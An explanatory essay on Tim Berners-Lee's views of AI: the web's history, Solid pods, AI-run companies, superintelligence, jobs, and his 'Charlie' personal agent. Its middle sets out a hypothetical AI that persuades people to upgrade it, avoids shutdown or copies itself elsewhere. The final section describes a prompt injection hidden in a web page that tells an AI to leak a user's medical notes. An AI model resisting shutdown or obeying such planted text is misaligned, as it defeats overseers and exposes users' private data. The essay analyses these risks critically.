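# Tim Berners-Lee on AI: Dangers, Personal Agents and Governance

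## Who is Tim Berners-Lee, and what shapes his view of AI?

Sir Tim Berners-Lee (born 1955) is a British computer scientist who invented the World Wide Web in 1989 while working at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. In 1994 he founded the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), where companies and researchers agree on technical standards for the web. In 2017 he received the Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing. W3C's biography page, *Tim Berners-Lee*, says he is currently co-founder and chief technology officer of Inrupt, which builds and sells technology that lets people keep their personal data in stores they control.

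Berners-Lee has spoken about advanced AI since at least 2014. He has spent his career working on standards for moving information between computers and, more recently, on who controls that information. Both have shaped his views on AI. He wants an international AI laboratory modeled on CERN, and he wants everyone to have a personal AI agent, which he calls Charlie, that works for its user.

### The web and its release

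Berners-Lee first worked at CERN in 1980, on a short contract, and wrote a hypertext program there called Enquire. Hypertext is text with links that a reader can follow from one passage to another. According to Addison Wesley Longman's *A history of HTML* (1998), a worldwide hypertext system was hard to build because researchers kept their papers on incompatible computers in incompatible formats, and because the hypertext packages of the day, such as Apple's Hypercard, could link only to files on the same machine.

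His answer was a few conventions simple enough for other people to build on. Every document gets an address. HTTP, a protocol, lets one computer request the document at that address from another. HTML, a markup language, labels the parts of a text (heading, paragraph, list) so that any machine can display it, and one of its tags links a phrase to any other address. He borrowed most of HTML from an existing international standard and added the links himself. Shears (2025), reviewing his memoir for Physics World in *Tim Berners-Lee*, recalls that people at CERN only took to the web properly once the laboratory's phone book was on it.

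On 30 April 1993 CERN put a basic web browser, a basic server and a library of shared code in the public domain, in a statement quoted in its *Licensing the Web*. Anyone could now build on them without asking or paying CERN. The timing was good because Gopher, a rival system for finding documents over the Internet, was starting to charge fees (Mukherjee, 2026, *Today I learned why Tim Berners-Lee chose not to patent the World...*).

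At the Dalkey Book Festival in June 2026, Berners-Lee spoke of a "battle" to convince people that the web should be free, and said that getting CERN's director to sign away royalties "was a pivotal moment" (Finn, 2026, *'We have the power to change the internet for the better'*). CERN Courier's *CERN’s ultimate act of openness* (2019) gives more of the credit to the laboratory's founding convention of 1953, which requires CERN to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. The two accounts are broadly compatible. Berners-Lee had to win the argument, but at CERN he could appeal to a rule that a private employer would not have had.

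Public domain release also meant that anyone could alter the code and make their version proprietary. In November 1994 François Flückiger, who had taken over the web team at CERN, released the next version of the server under a licence instead. It stayed free to use and change, but CERN kept the copyright to protect against appropriation. Even that licence let companies publish altered versions on their own terms, and CERN later moved to stricter licences. By 1994 browser makers were trying to gain control of the web, even though CERN had given it away.

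### How rivals came to share HTML

Each browser maker was adding its own tags to HTML, so a page that worked in one browser could break in another. Marc Andreessen's team at the University of Illinois added images to its Mosaic browser in its own way, though other developers preferred a different approach. His next company, Netscape, kept inventing tags without discussing them first. The obvious place to settle this was the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open volunteer body that sets Internet standards by rough consensus, but its HTML group was overwhelmed by its own email. One member returned from three days away to more than 2,000 messages.

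W3C was meant to be faster. Its members paid a fee according to their size, and about 25 people came to the first meeting, at MIT in December 1994, according to CSS-Tricks, a publication for web developers. Berners-Lee's colleague Dave Raggett made the breakthrough on HTML in November 1995, when he got representatives of Netscape, Microsoft, Sun and a few others to meet near Chicago. W3C set up a standing board the following February. In one W3C negotiation, Netscape would drop a tag that made text blink only if Microsoft dropped one that made text move across the screen, and both tags were dropped.

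In March 1996, W3C's press release *The W3 Consortium Takes Leadership Role in the Development of HTML* (1996) quoted a Microsoft vice president as being "pleasantly surprised" at how well this was going. Two months later, W3C's *The W3 Consortium Announces HTML 3.2* (1996) introduced a version of the language that Microsoft, Netscape, IBM and Sun had helped to write.

In The Verge's *Sir Tim Berners-Lee doesn’t think AI will destroy the web* (November 2025), Berners-Lee told Nilay Patel, host of the podcast Decoder, why they had agreed. He said he had persuaded people in the companies that a single web would grow exponentially and that their own part of it would become huge too. If there were many little webs, "they would each die".

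This argument appeals to the companies' self-interest, so it works only as long as they believe it. W3C calls its documents recommendations because it cannot make anyone follow them. A former head of communications told an interviewer that W3C was not going to play "Web cops for compliance". In 1997 Microsoft and Netscape diverged again, over a set of features called Dynamic HTML, and some developers resorted to banners telling visitors which browser to use. By August 1998, 450 developers and designers had joined a campaign to push the browser makers back to the standards. Berners-Lee therefore has a real precedent to bring to AI, but it involved rivals agreeing on formats when each expected to gain, and W3C was not asking Netscape to build a less powerful browser.

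### The Semantic Web, and AI as its missing part

HTML lets a computer display a page without any information about what the page means. The Semantic Web is Berners-Lee's long-running project to supply that information, as data that machines can read and combine. Its basic unit is a statement in three parts. Champin and Lindström (2026), in *RDF 1.2 Primer*, a draft W3C introduction to the format, use an example that comes down to two such statements:

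- Bob | has an interest in | the Mona Lisa
- the Mona Lisa | has as its painter | Leonardo da Vinci

Suppose a social network publishes the first statement and the public database Wikidata publishes the second. Both identify the painting by the same web address, so a program can join them and find people interested in Leonardo's paintings, which it could not do from either source alone. Berners-Lee (2012), in *Linked Data*, also mentioned government spending, potholes and the location of taxis.

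Most website owners never wrote those statements, though. MIT Technology Review reported that the project, 15 years in the making, had met "its share of skepticism", but that Berners-Lee was sure it would soon be accepted. Talking to Patel in 2025, he claimed success with linked public databases, on subjects such as proteins and geography, and with Schema.org, a vocabulary that site owners use to describe their pages to search engines. (He called it Google's project; Champin and Lindström credit a group of search providers.) Nobody had built a tool for turning ordinary pages into structured data. "Now AI will do that," he said, and he expects AI systems to exchange the results in Semantic Web form because that is the most efficient way.

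The first half of this is easy to believe, since large language models, AI systems trained on vast amounts of text, are good at extracting names, dates and relations from a page. The second half is a forecast. A statement extracted by a model also carries less authority than one a museum publishes about a painting, because the museum vouches for its statement, whereas the model may have misread the page.

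Patel objected to the lack of consent. Berners-Lee's old campaign asked database owners to open their databases, and they could refuse. AI companies, Patel said, are "in the business of extraction" and take what is on the page whether or not anyone has offered it. When Patel asked directly whether he saw the unfairness in that trade, Berners-Lee answered the part of the question about the Semantic Web but did not address fairness. He said a system for giving owners back control is technically possible, because Semantic Web formats can express rules about data as well as the data itself, and HTTP has an error code for "payment required". But he was unsure "whether or not you get anybody using it".

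That doubt is most of the problem, because websites already have a file, robots.txt, that tells automated crawlers what to leave alone, but it works only if the crawlers' operators choose to respect it. Elsewhere in the interview, Berners-Lee did worry that if people get their answers from an AI and stop following links, publishers will lose the advertising income that pays for their pages.

### Solid, pods and Inrupt

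His own remedy begins with personal data. An ordinary app stores its users' data in its company's database. Solid, an open protocol that grew out of Berners-Lee's research group at MIT, instead stores the data in a separate "pod", which Inrupt markets as a data wallet. The user decides which apps may read the pod or add to it. A running app and a calendar could use the same pod, and someone who stopped using the running app would keep the record of every run.

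A pod still needs a host, and Berners-Lee acknowledged to Patel that people who use Solid are trusting a company to look after their data, just as they trust Apple or Google now. He claims Solid is an improvement because the company does this in a standard way that works with other companies' systems, which should make it possible to leave.

Inrupt, which launched in 2018, sells server software for hosting pods on a large scale. Solid is open, but Inrupt's main server product is not open source. Berners-Lee told Patel about a trial with the BBC, a system the government of Flanders uses to deal with its citizens, and talks with the payments company Visa about AI agents that shop. He said Solid was ready for developers and would be ready for everyone else in "a year or so".

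He therefore has a commercial interest in the remedy he recommends. In *Tim Berners-Lee on why we shouldn’t be afraid of AI*, an essay for his publisher, he argues that a personal AI needs our data and that we can trust it only if we have "ultimate control". His company sells what he is describing. The advice may still be right, and the MIT research came before the company. But his assurance that data wallets will work should count for less than evidence from people with no commercial interest in them.

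### The memoir

He made the case in his book *This Is for Everyone*, written with the journalist Stephen Witt and published in September 2025. The title is the phrase he sent around the stadium in lights at the opening of the 2012 London Olympics. The book covers his childhood, his time at CERN and W3C, and the state of the web today. Publishers Weekly called it a "knotty memoir-cum-manifesto". He discusses AI mostly near the end, along with privacy and the misuse of data.

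Reviewers liked the history and the optimism but had reservations. Shears recommended the book as an easy read "from an important voice", but found little reflection on Berners-Lee's own motives and thought him "perhaps still a little naïve" for expecting everyone's values to align this time. Good Reading's *This Is For Everyone by Tim Berners-Lee* (2025) gave the book four stars out of five despite finding the prose rather flat. A web developer's review, Frequal's *This Is For Everyone*, pointed out that the last part promotes a commercial product.

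The most useful review is *This Review is for Everyone* by Brian Carpenter, who knew Berners-Lee at CERN in 1980 and whose group later connected the laboratory to the Internet. Carpenter lists the book's errors page by page. He points out that HTTP is an IETF standard, though the book implies otherwise, and that he made the decision to adopt the Internet's protocols at CERN; Ben Segal did not persuade the laboratory to do so. He also says the book "skirts over" the founding of W3C. By his account, CERN's managers were dismayed by a plan for CERN to channel European Commission money to an organisation based almost entirely in Massachusetts, so they stayed out, except as an ordinary member. CSS-Tricks instead attributes CERN's decision to the budget for its new particle collider, which the laboratory approved that same month. The consortium lost its intended European host within about two months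 of its founding.

Several of these corrections concern Carpenter's own part in events, so he is not a disinterested witness. (Shears's review also contains an error, dating Berners-Lee's first stay at CERN to 1985, five years late.) The errors Carpenter corrects are in the history of institutions, which Berners-Lee draws on when he proposes new ones. None are in the chapters on AI, which Carpenter thinks "very important". Carpenter has "no idea" whether the data wallet will succeed, and says that if it does, it will be against the interests of all the big companies now degrading the web.

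### What he took from social media

Berners-Lee's early advice about bad material on the web, as Shears summarized it, was to share good things and not go looking for bad ones. He had not anticipated algorithms that would find the bad things for people. In March 2018 he was ready to suggest regulation, as reported in *Why the Web Needs More Regulation, Not Less* (Meyer, 2018). "We've looked to the platforms themselves for answers," he wrote, at a time when each change they made already affected millions. By 2025 he wanted particular designs banned, as shown by the headline of his New Scientist interview, *You have to specifically outlaw addictive systems* (Revell, 2025).

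The common lesson in these statements is that the rules came too late, after the companies that held the data had gained power. Berners-Lee told Patel that when a market and a network are combined, "you end up with monopolies," such as one dominant browser, one search engine and one social network. Apps can track their users better than open web pages can, and people cannot store in Google's cloud what they store with Apple. Asked whether market forces alone would open these systems up, he said he could not see it happening.

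Others read the same history differently. Carpenter blames the Clinton administration's privatisation of the Internet's naming system in the 1990s, which in his view handed the whole network over to capitalism. Patel suspects that users are to blame, because they tell surveys that they care about privacy and then open Instagram. Berners-Lee replied that it is "really hard to tell what users are going to do". If Patel is right, earlier rules would have helped less than Berners-Lee supposes, and users will be just as indifferent to pods.

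He is still hopeful. "We can fix the internet," he told the Guardian, according to PC Gamer's *'We can fix the internet' says Tim Berners-Lee*, and in his essay for his publisher he calls the future of AI "something we build". John Bruce, his co-founder at Inrupt, was gloomier in a June 2026 AFP interview, published by New Vision as *Tim Berners-Lee calls for AI to preserve 'original values' of web* (2026). Bruce said AI models have "had unfettered access to everybody's data now". If that is right, the rules are already late for AI as well, and a data wallet can protect only the data people have not yet handed over.

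## What dangers does he see, and has his concern grown?

Berners-Lee's worries about AI include personal data, but the one he has returned to most often is a company run by a computer.

### The company that runs itself

According to Warman's *Web inventor 'Computers are getting smarter. We’re not' Jobs will disappear*, Berners-Lee said in October 2014 that companies were "increasingly going to be run by computers", and that computers were getting smarter "and we are not". He did not sound alarmed. He advised embracing the technology, and most of his examples were cheerful, such as a tax return that already lists what each expense was for, or a machine that notifies a hospital that the machine's owner is not exercising enough.

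He took the idea to Cannes Lions, the advertising industry's festival, in 2015. The marketing site Netimperative reported that he dismissed the cliché of physical robots running the world and described holding companies that would make investment decisions from data and algorithms, without human input. The site gets the name of W3C wrong, so its paraphrase may be imprecise elsewhere too. He advised businesses to publish data about their products, because customers' software agents would be reading it.

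By April 2017 the idea had become more worrying. At a finance conference in London, Berners-Lee described a scenario that started with AI deciding who gets a mortgage and which companies to buy, as Carey (2017) reported in *Sir Tim Berners-Lee lays out nightmare scenario where AI runs the financial...*. The AI would then found its own companies, "generating new versions of itself to run these companies", leading to "survival of the fittest" among them.

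This is an argument from evolution. An AI system that runs a company makes a slightly altered copy of itself to run another. Companies that do badly close, and the systems behind the successful ones make more copies. After enough rounds, the versions that remain are those best at staying in business, even if nobody programmed them to try to survive. The people who wrote the original may not understand how the later ones work. Carey compared this to Elon Musk's story of a self-improving strawberry picker that turns the whole world into strawberry fields. But Berners-Lee named a narrower danger. He wondered how anyone could ensure that such companies were fair, or explain to a computer what fairness means.

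Readers of the technology news site Slashdot argued about the scenario the next day, under *Sir Tim Berners-Lee Lays Out Nightmare Scenario Where AI Runs the Financial...* (2017). One thought investors would never allow it, because a human chief executive can explain a strange decision and owners can fire one who fails, but programmers often cannot work out why a deep-learning system did what it did. Firms that use trading algorithms already limit how much money they can handle. Another reader replied that if AI chief executives got much better results, companies would have to use them or lose to competitors that did.

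Trading limits show that owners will hold a machine back when they can see a loss coming, but they may not if it means giving up a profit.

### The Dell EMC World talk

Berners-Lee took up that point at a Dell conference in Las Vegas in May 2017. The fullest account is *Internet founder speaks out on AI fear, the singularity, and beautiful robots*, by Schaefer, a marketing consultant. Dell paid Schaefer's expenses and had also hired him for other work, though that gave him no obvious reason to make up warnings about AI. Adam Shepherd covered the same talk for ITPro, so readers can check some of Schaefer's quotations against his report.

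According to Schaefer, Berners-Lee said that firms hand decisions to computers because their competitors do: "We want our computers to be the best so we can survive in business." He said this had already happened in fast stock trading, which no human can do. His other example was a sales team whose bonuses depend on following the tactics that an AI system knows will work. "Computers will be programming the people," he said, meaning that the system would in effect direct the staff, without anyone having decided to put it in charge.

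Berners-Lee was not reassured by humans still being at the top of these companies, because people "cannot be trusted to make the right decision". He said dystopia would be a company program in the cloud, which is "much more boring than a cute robot taking over the world".

He then turned to the singularity, the hypothesis that AI will start to improve itself, each generation building a smarter one faster than the last, until it far surpasses human intelligence. Schaefer writes that Berners-Lee said this will happen, most likely within 50 years, and that civilization will need some kind of protection. Berners-Lee did not think the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics would do. These tell a robot not to harm people, to obey them, and to protect itself, in that order of priority. He objected that they assume a perfectly rational, predictable robot, whereas a robot that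 can hold a conversation has to make judgments. (It might have to judge, for example, whether telling someone a painful truth counts as harm.)

He said a superintelligence could arrange the world to suit itself, and "accidentally we all get wiped out". Or it might keep humans as pets, take away their nuclear weapons and look after them. He guessed that the outcome would fall somewhere in between. He also mentioned, without endorsing it, the belief that humans exist to build something better than themselves.

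Berners-Lee probably said that he expected a singularity within decades, but the 50-year figure is less certain. It comes from Schaefer's paraphrase, not a quotation, and Shepherd's report does not mention the singularity. The two accounts agree closely where they overlap, on jobs, and both mention the smart tractor and the newspaper editors. But Schaefer also quotes Berners-Lee as saying that "quantum intelligence" was already sitting in the cloud, which makes little sense and may be a mishearing.

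### Fair decisions

Berners-Lee also discussed unfair decisions in the talk. A machine that learns from existing data will pick up the prejudices in that data, and may draw false conclusions about an ethnic group. His other example was fake news. Facebook had hired thousands of people to remove it, and an AI system might learn to do their job from their past decisions, but it would also inherit their biases.

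He went on to say that a decision that is fair from one point of view is "by definition" unfair from another. This is a separate problem that better data does not solve. Suppose that 100 people from each of two groups apply for mortgages, and 10 in the first group and 30 in the second would default. A computer correctly refuses 80% of the future defaulters in each group and wrongly refuses 10% of the people who would have repaid. It therefore refuses 17 people in the first group, 9 of whom would have repaid, and 31 in the second, 7 of whom would have repaid. Although the error rates are the same for both groups, more than half of the refusals in the first are mistakes, compared with less than a quarter in the second. The lender could even out those shares only by refusing more people who would have repaid, or approving more who would default, in one of the groups.

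"By definition" is too strong, because the conflict disappears if both groups default at the same rate. Otherwise he was right that someone has to choose which kind of fairness matters more. He does not mention biased decisions in his 2025 essay on AI, though the problem remains.

### The 2025 version

ChatGPT did not seem to alarm Berners-Lee at first. In February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT's release, *The inventor of the web says we’ll all have a personal ChatGPT-style...* (Taylor, 2023) reported that he thought such chatbots could make good personal assistants.

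In the essay for his publisher, Berners-Lee is both more hopeful and more worried. He imagines an AI system that runs a company's public relations department and gets so good at persuasion that it manipulates the public. If it ran the whole company, it could choose goals that are bad for humanity. It could then argue for upgrades to itself until it is even more intelligent and "out of control". He concludes that such an AI "must be contained", meaning that it should not be able to act on the outside world without permission.

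In 2017, the danger came from competition among many AI companies, none of which had to persuade anyone of anything. In the essay, the AI system instead gains power by persuading people to give it more. He made the same point in January 2026, when he told the Guardian, as PC Gamer reported, that a superintelligence must not be able to "persuade people to let it run the world". An AI system that can do that is harder to contain, because the people guarding it have to resist its arguments as well as keep it off the network.

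In the essay, Berners-Lee does not explain why an AI chief executive would pick harmful goals, but his account of social media suggests one way it could happen. The platforms set out to keep people's attention, and that was enough to produce an internet he now calls "optimised for nastiness", even if nobody wanted that result. He also does not explain why the system would seek an upgrade. The usual argument in AI safety is that more intelligence helps with almost any goal, so a system whose only goal is to increase profits would have a reason to ask for one. Berners-Lee's 2017 argument about competition explains well why a board would agree, since a board that refuses may lose to one that says yes.

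The biggest gap in the argument is the step from "more intelligent" to "out of control". A company can switch off an AI chief executive that runs on its own servers. For the scenario to happen, the system would have to talk people out of switching it off, copy itself somewhere else, or become so useful that nobody wants to turn it off. All of these are possible, but Berners-Lee does not argue for any of them.

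Berners-Lee relies partly on other people's judgment. He says Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for their work on neural networks, "have voiced profound concerns, and I believe we should listen to them". In 2017, according to Schaefer, he cited Bill Gates and Elon Musk on machines smarter than us. Hinton and Bengio are better authorities on how AI systems work, but expertise in building them does not settle what a superintelligence would do. Berners-Lee gives no probability or date of his own for a catastrophe.

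### Could the machine be conscious?

He has always dismissed the frightening robots in movies, and in the essay he says that sentient machines turning on their creators are "not my concern". But he thinks machines will probably become conscious eventually.

His reasoning goes back to a conversation with Google co-founder Larry Page. Berners-Lee told Page that AI could imitate many functions of the brain but did not seem to have a "stream of consciousness". He then wondered whether consciousness might be just another complex system that would seem less mysterious once someone had built it. In the essay he adds that he sees no fundamental reason to distinguish intelligence in silicon from intelligence in living matter, and that "any intelligence is what it appears to be". Large language models have in effect passed Alan Turing's test, which requires a machine's conversation to be indistinguishable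 from a human's. He thinks that if a machine could simulate consciousness perfectly, whether it was "truly" conscious would be a question for philosophers.

This moves too quickly from intelligence to consciousness. Turing's test measures what a machine can do, which is a reasonable way to judge intelligence. Consciousness is about whether there is anything it feels like to be the machine. A language model that has learned from millions of human descriptions of joy and fear will produce convincing ones whether or not it feels anything, so its words alone are weak evidence of consciousness.

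He also compares the number of connections in a neural network with the number of neurons in a human brain. Each neuron has thousands of connections, so it would be fairer to compare connections in both, which makes the brain look much bigger. These problems don't show that machine consciousness is impossible, but they make "probable" look more like a guess than a finding.

His warnings about AI do not depend on it having an inner life. A program acting as chief executive could manipulate people and pursue bad goals without one.

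### Jobs

He has become more optimistic about jobs since 2017, and his view in 2025 is close to his view in 2014. In 2014 he told Warman that the boring jobs would go first, that computers might later take over more interesting work such as creating drugs, and that the important thing was to find people "exciting creative fun jobs that never existed before". He thought demand for software developers would be almost infinite. He also suggested that small-scale farming might become more like performance art, with customers who know the person growing their food.

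At Dell EMC World he was much gloomier. According to Schaefer, he said the economy would be fine because the work would get done, but by fewer people. The bigger issue was how to keep a "permanently un-employed population" occupied. "How do we learn to respect people who no longer work?" he asked. He called a universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone, "an interesting idea". ITPro's headline made him sound keener on it than his words did, since Shepherd quotes him as saying that "a lot of people" had described it as a useful tool.

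Schaefer reports him saying that machines will do a huge number of "our" jobs, while Shepherd has "the current" jobs, which leaves room for new ones. Only Schaefer reports the permanently unemployed population, but he quotes several sentences that all suggest the same thing, so he is unlikely to have misheard.

In 2025 Berners-Lee wrote that he did not believe AI would lead to "mass, permanent unemployment". He did not mention that he had once been more pessimistic. He expected AI to take over the grunt work and leave people to concentrate on creativity, critical thinking, emotional intelligence and compassion. He cited the web, which endangered travel agencies and newspapers while creating immense value, and his own use of Microsoft's Copilot for simple coding. He still wanted safety nets for people who lose their jobs.

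This is the least convincing part of the essay, because the rest of it undercuts his optimism. If there is no fundamental difference between intelligence in silicon and in living matter, it is hard to see why creativity and critical thinking should stay human. Running a company is not grunt work either, and he has predicted since 2014 that computers will do it. He could reply that people will still want a human nurse or farmer even when a machine is as good, which is roughly what his remark about farming implied. But that preference may not cover enough jobs. The history of the web gives his optimism little support, because the web could not do the new jobs it created.

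### The web's income

His worry that AI will cost publishers their advertising income is more recent and more immediate. Search Engine Land's *Tim Berners-Lee warns AI may collapse the ad-funded web* quotes him as saying in the Decoder interview, "That whole model crumbles." A newspaper might publish a recipe, for example, and earn a little each time someone sees the ads on the page. If a chatbot reads the page and gives its users the recipe, the newspaper earns no advertising income from them, though it paid for the work.

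Slashdot's *Tim Berners-Lee Says AI Will Not Destroy the Web* presented the same interview as good news. Both headlines are fair, because he thinks that AI will help the web as a system of linked data but may ruin the business that pays for many of its pages. Search Engine Land's readers make their living from search traffic, so its headline unsurprisingly focused on the second point.

He has never been fond of the advertising business. In 2017 he asked whether targeted advertising was ethical, and in his 2025 essay he criticizes an economy "designed to capture our eyeballs for advertisers". But he worries that it will disappear with nothing to replace it. He mentioned micropayments to Patel as an alternative, meaning very small charges for each page. W3C and MIT had both worked on them over the years, but these projects go back decades and haven't replaced advertising, which is not encouraging.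 AI companies also have a stake in this, because their models learn from pages that someone has to be paid to write.

### Has the concern grown?

His concern about superintelligence has become more urgent, and he has moved from wanting general safeguards to wanting a particular institution soon. In 2017 he thought that a singularity was probably within 50 years and that there would have to be some controls. By January 2026, according to PC Gamer's report of his Guardian interview, he thought "the horse is bolting" and could see no way for scientists to decide whether an AI system was safe without something like a CERN for AI.

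But he had not become more pessimistic about how badly things could go. He had already raised the accidental end of humanity in the Dell talk, and he puts nothing so stark in the essay. He had not given up either. In its review of the memoir, the Indian newspaper The Tribune quotes him as believing there is "still time to build machines that serve humans".

His interviews later in 2026 were calmer. In June he told AFP that AI was "exciting" and would benefit from regulation, according to New Vision. He regretted that AI had no equivalent of W3C, but his stated reason was that its developers were missing out on the benefits of working together. He said much more about personal data than about superintelligence.

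In August the Turkish newspaper Sabah picked up an interview he had given to La Libre at VivaTech, a technology fair in France. In *Web'in mucidi Tim Berners-Lee'den yapay zeka uyarısı* (2026), he says it is still up to us to develop technology for the common good, and not only for company profits. The newspaper also warns of AI systems getting past their own safety barriers, but does not quote him on this. Two weeks later, Journal du Net published *Les IA ne travaillent pas dans l'intérêt des utilisateurs* (2026), a joint interview with him and John Bruce of Inrupt. Its full headline attributes to both men the statement that AIs work for the companies behind them and not in the interest of users.

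The occasion probably explains much of this. Bruce was also interviewed for the AFP story, and in both cases the conversation turned to the problem that Inrupt's products are meant to solve. The Guardian interview was part of a book tour, so Berners-Lee could talk about anything in the book. He had adapted to his audience before, discussing mortgages with bankers and product data with advertisers, and telling Dell's customers that the AI to worry about might already be in their data centers.

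He raised the prospect of a company run by AI with all of those audiences, and again in an essay for general readers, so the concern is clearly sincere. His alarm about superintelligence is harder to measure because the evidence comes mainly from the essay and one interview, a few months apart. He said less about it in the summer that followed, but that may only be because reporters were asking him about data.

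## What is Charlie, and would it protect its user?

Charlie began as a character in Berners-Lee's (2017) short story *Charlie works for Bob*. Bob is fed up with Alexa and Siri because they seem to work for other people, so he gets an AI of his own. Charlie coaches Bob on his exercise bike and suggests a longer session because a meeting has moved. It has looked through the overnight offers for his art and found none worth taking after fees. It has also planned a dinner for his vegan guests and saved 12% on the shopping. When Bob asks for the second time whom it works for, Charlie answers, "Legally, ethically and algorithmically, I work for you, Bob."

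Berners-Lee argues from this that trust and usefulness reinforce each other. Charlie works for Bob, so Bob trusts it and lets it see all his financial, health and social data. With that data, Charlie does a better job, so Bob trusts it more. The improvement comes from combining the data. A fitness app holds the bike rides and a calendar holds the meetings, but only a program that can read both would suggest staying on for the full hour.

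Berners-Lee knows that more data doesn't automatically make an assistant better. *Inference from Private Data* (Berners-Lee, 2023) mentions that the journalist Kevin Roose let Google's Bard read his Gmail and got no dramatic insight from it. Berners-Lee guessed that a model trained on public text had learned little about how private lives fit together. Models have improved a lot since then, so this part of the loop is easier to believe now.

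Nothing in the loop tests whether Charlie is loyal. Bob asks Charlie whom it works for and believes the answer. He trusts it more because it is useful, but a disloyal assistant can be useful too. Charlie could still save him 12% while secretly taking a commission from one of the grocers.

### A duty like a doctor's

Berners-Lee wants Charlie's loyalty to its user to be a professional duty. In 2023 he said that Charlie would legally work for its user, as an agent or a lawyer does, according to Taylor. In a September 2025 Guardian article, excerpted in Slashdot's *Tim Berners-Lee Urges New Open-Source Interoperable Data Standard, Protections from AI*, he wanted it bound by law, regulation and codes of conduct. He told Patel in the Verge interview that doctors and lawyers take oaths and must support the interests of the client, "not of the person who pays them".

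Berners-Lee doesn't explain what he means by "legally, ethically and algorithmically", but each word implies a different obligation. A legal duty would let Bob sue if it were breached. Software can't take an oath or pay damages, so the duty would have to fall on a company, probably the one that supplies Charlie. That company would have to keep Bob's secrets, tell him about conflicts of interest and put his interests ahead of its own. Ethics covers what the law leaves open, such as whether Charlie should tell Bob that his paintings are overpriced.

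The algorithmic part concerns what the program does. A company could sign a contract promising loyalty and still ship software that favors its partners, perhaps because someone tuned it on past sales. An auditor could test for this by showing Charlie the same pair of shoes with and without a commission for the supplier, and checking whether the commission moves the shoes up its list.

Berners-Lee also wants technology companies to make money differently. In the essay for his publisher, he contrasts today's attention economy, which distracts people so that advertisers can reach them, with an "intention economy", in which technology helps people do what they set out to do. If Bob wants running shoes, an intention business gains by helping him find the right pair in five minutes, rather than by keeping him scrolling for an hour as an attention business does.

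Sellers will still be interested in the user, because knowing what someone is about to buy is worth more to them than knowing what that person is looking at. They will also try to influence the agent. At an advertising technology event covered in Digiday's *Overheard at IAB Tech Lab Summit*, Berners-Lee raised the possibility of standards for signaling intent.

Who pays for Charlie could also affect whether it protects its user. Inrupt plans to offer Charlie through banks, phone companies and retailers, and promises on its website an AI that has "the best interests of both organizations and their customers" in mind. Those interests usually coincide, but not when Bob asks his bank's Charlie whether he should move his savings to another bank. By the standard Berners-Lee gave Patel, Charlie should tell him to move them if the other bank is better, but Inrupt tells businesses that Charlie will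 help them keep their customers.

In *Why Agentic Wallets™?*, Bruce (2025) suggests that people may end up with one Charlie for travel and another for money, each supplied by a business in that field. That might limit the damage any one agent could do, but it would also weaken the loop if each agent saw only part of Bob's life.

### One request, step by step

Inrupt's *Charlie Makes an Appearance* (2026) gives the fullest description of how Charlie works. Inrupt published it after Berners-Lee and John Bruce presented Charlie at the SXSW festival in London that June. Charlie sits between the user's pod, which Inrupt also calls a vault, and a large language model run by another company. Suppose Bob wants to know which running shoes to buy.

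He has already gathered his data in the pod, including his running log, old receipts, a physiotherapist's notes and his mortgage. When he asks his question, Charlie works out which data is relevant, in this case the running log and the knee injury but not the mortgage. Charlie also recommends a model for the task, according to Inrupt's *Meet Charlie*. The outside model has not yet received anything.

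Charlie then strips out anything that identifies Bob directly and alters the rest, so that the details stay close enough to the truth for a useful answer. Berners-Lee told AFP that Charlie will "tweak" personal information, as New Vision reported. The user can check what is going out, or so the festival promised in SXSW London's *Meet Charlie* (2026). With invented details, Bob's request might look like this:

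| Detail | In Bob's pod | What the outside model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Name and address | Bob Hale, 14 Mill Lane | Nothing |
| Age | 47 | 50 |
| Weekly running | 42 km | 45 km |
| Injury | Left knee, treated in March | Knee pain this year |
| Race | Lisbon, 11 October | An autumn marathon |
| Budget | £140 | £150 |
| Mortgage | £182,000 | Nothing |

The model suggests three pairs. Charlie could check them against the pod and drop one that costs £148, or a brand that Bob sent back last year. When Bob orders, the shop needs his real name, address and card number, so the disguise doesn't hide him from the shop. If the company behind the model also handles the purchase, it learns who he is after all.

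Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of The Atlantic, interviewed the two founders at VivaTech and was delighted by the idea of giving a model false data. In Inrupt's *The feature that makes Charlie “the most interesting thing in tech”* (2026), he describes it as a trade-off between privacy and the quality of the answer, since the advice might be less useful if some of the details were slightly wrong.

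Charlie can probably change the details in a question about shoes and still get a useful answer. But suppose Bob earns £59,400 and asks about a benefit with an income limit of £60,000. If Charlie changes his income to £61,000, the answer will be that he doesn't qualify. If he asks whether two medicines are safe together and Charlie swaps one for a similar one, the answer could be dangerous. Charlie has to identify which facts it can safely change, and that may require having much of the answer already.

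### Could the model's owner work out who Bob is?

Removing a name does not make someone anonymous, because a few ordinary facts together can fit very few people. Suppose the company behind the model can tell that the shoe request came from a city with a million adults. If one in 50 runs about as far as Bob each week, 20,000 people match. If one in six of those is around 50, about 3,300 remain. If one in ten of those is training for an autumn marathon, about 330 remain, and if one in 20 of those has had knee pain this year, about 17 remain. Bob's next question, about selling his paintings, could easily single him out. Anyone who wanted his name could then compare the details with published race results or a public profile on a running app.

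This calculation already uses the altered figures. Vaguer ones would leave more people who fit, but they would also make the advice worse.

Altering the numbers also protects Bob less when Charlie sends many requests. Suppose Charlie adds a new random error to Bob's weekly distance each time, typically about 5 km. The error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of values, so the company could average the figures from 25 requests and be within about 1 km of the true distance (5 divided by the square root of 25). Charlie could prevent that by always sending the same false figure, but then the company could use the repeated figure to recognize Bob's requests as coming from one person.

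Sending many people's requests through one shared account would make them harder to link. But SXSW London described Charlie as standing in front of "the AI tools you already use", and if Bob uses his own paid account, the company already has his name. The false details would still give him some protection by making the company's picture of his life less accurate, but Berners-Lee's assurance to AFP that the model "can't really use that to identify you" is too strong.

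### Hostile text

Someone could also attack Charlie directly, using what security researchers call prompt injection. A language model receives both its instructions and the material it is working on as text, and it can mistake one for the other. A dishonest shoe seller could write on a web page, in white letters on a white background, that any AI reading the page should copy the buyer's medical notes into the delivery instructions. Bob would not see this, but a model might obey it.

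Inrupt's design helps if the attacker fools the outside model, because that model can leak only what Charlie sent it, which is safer than giving a chatbot a whole inbox. Fooling Charlie itself would be much worse, since Charlie can read the pod. Bob wouldn't have to visit a bad website for this to happen, because anyone can send him an email, and if he keeps his email in the pod, the attacker's text is already inside. In *The Vision of a new World*, Berners-Lee (2024) says Charlie must also have access to data that other people share with its user at home and at work. That access would give attackers more ways in.

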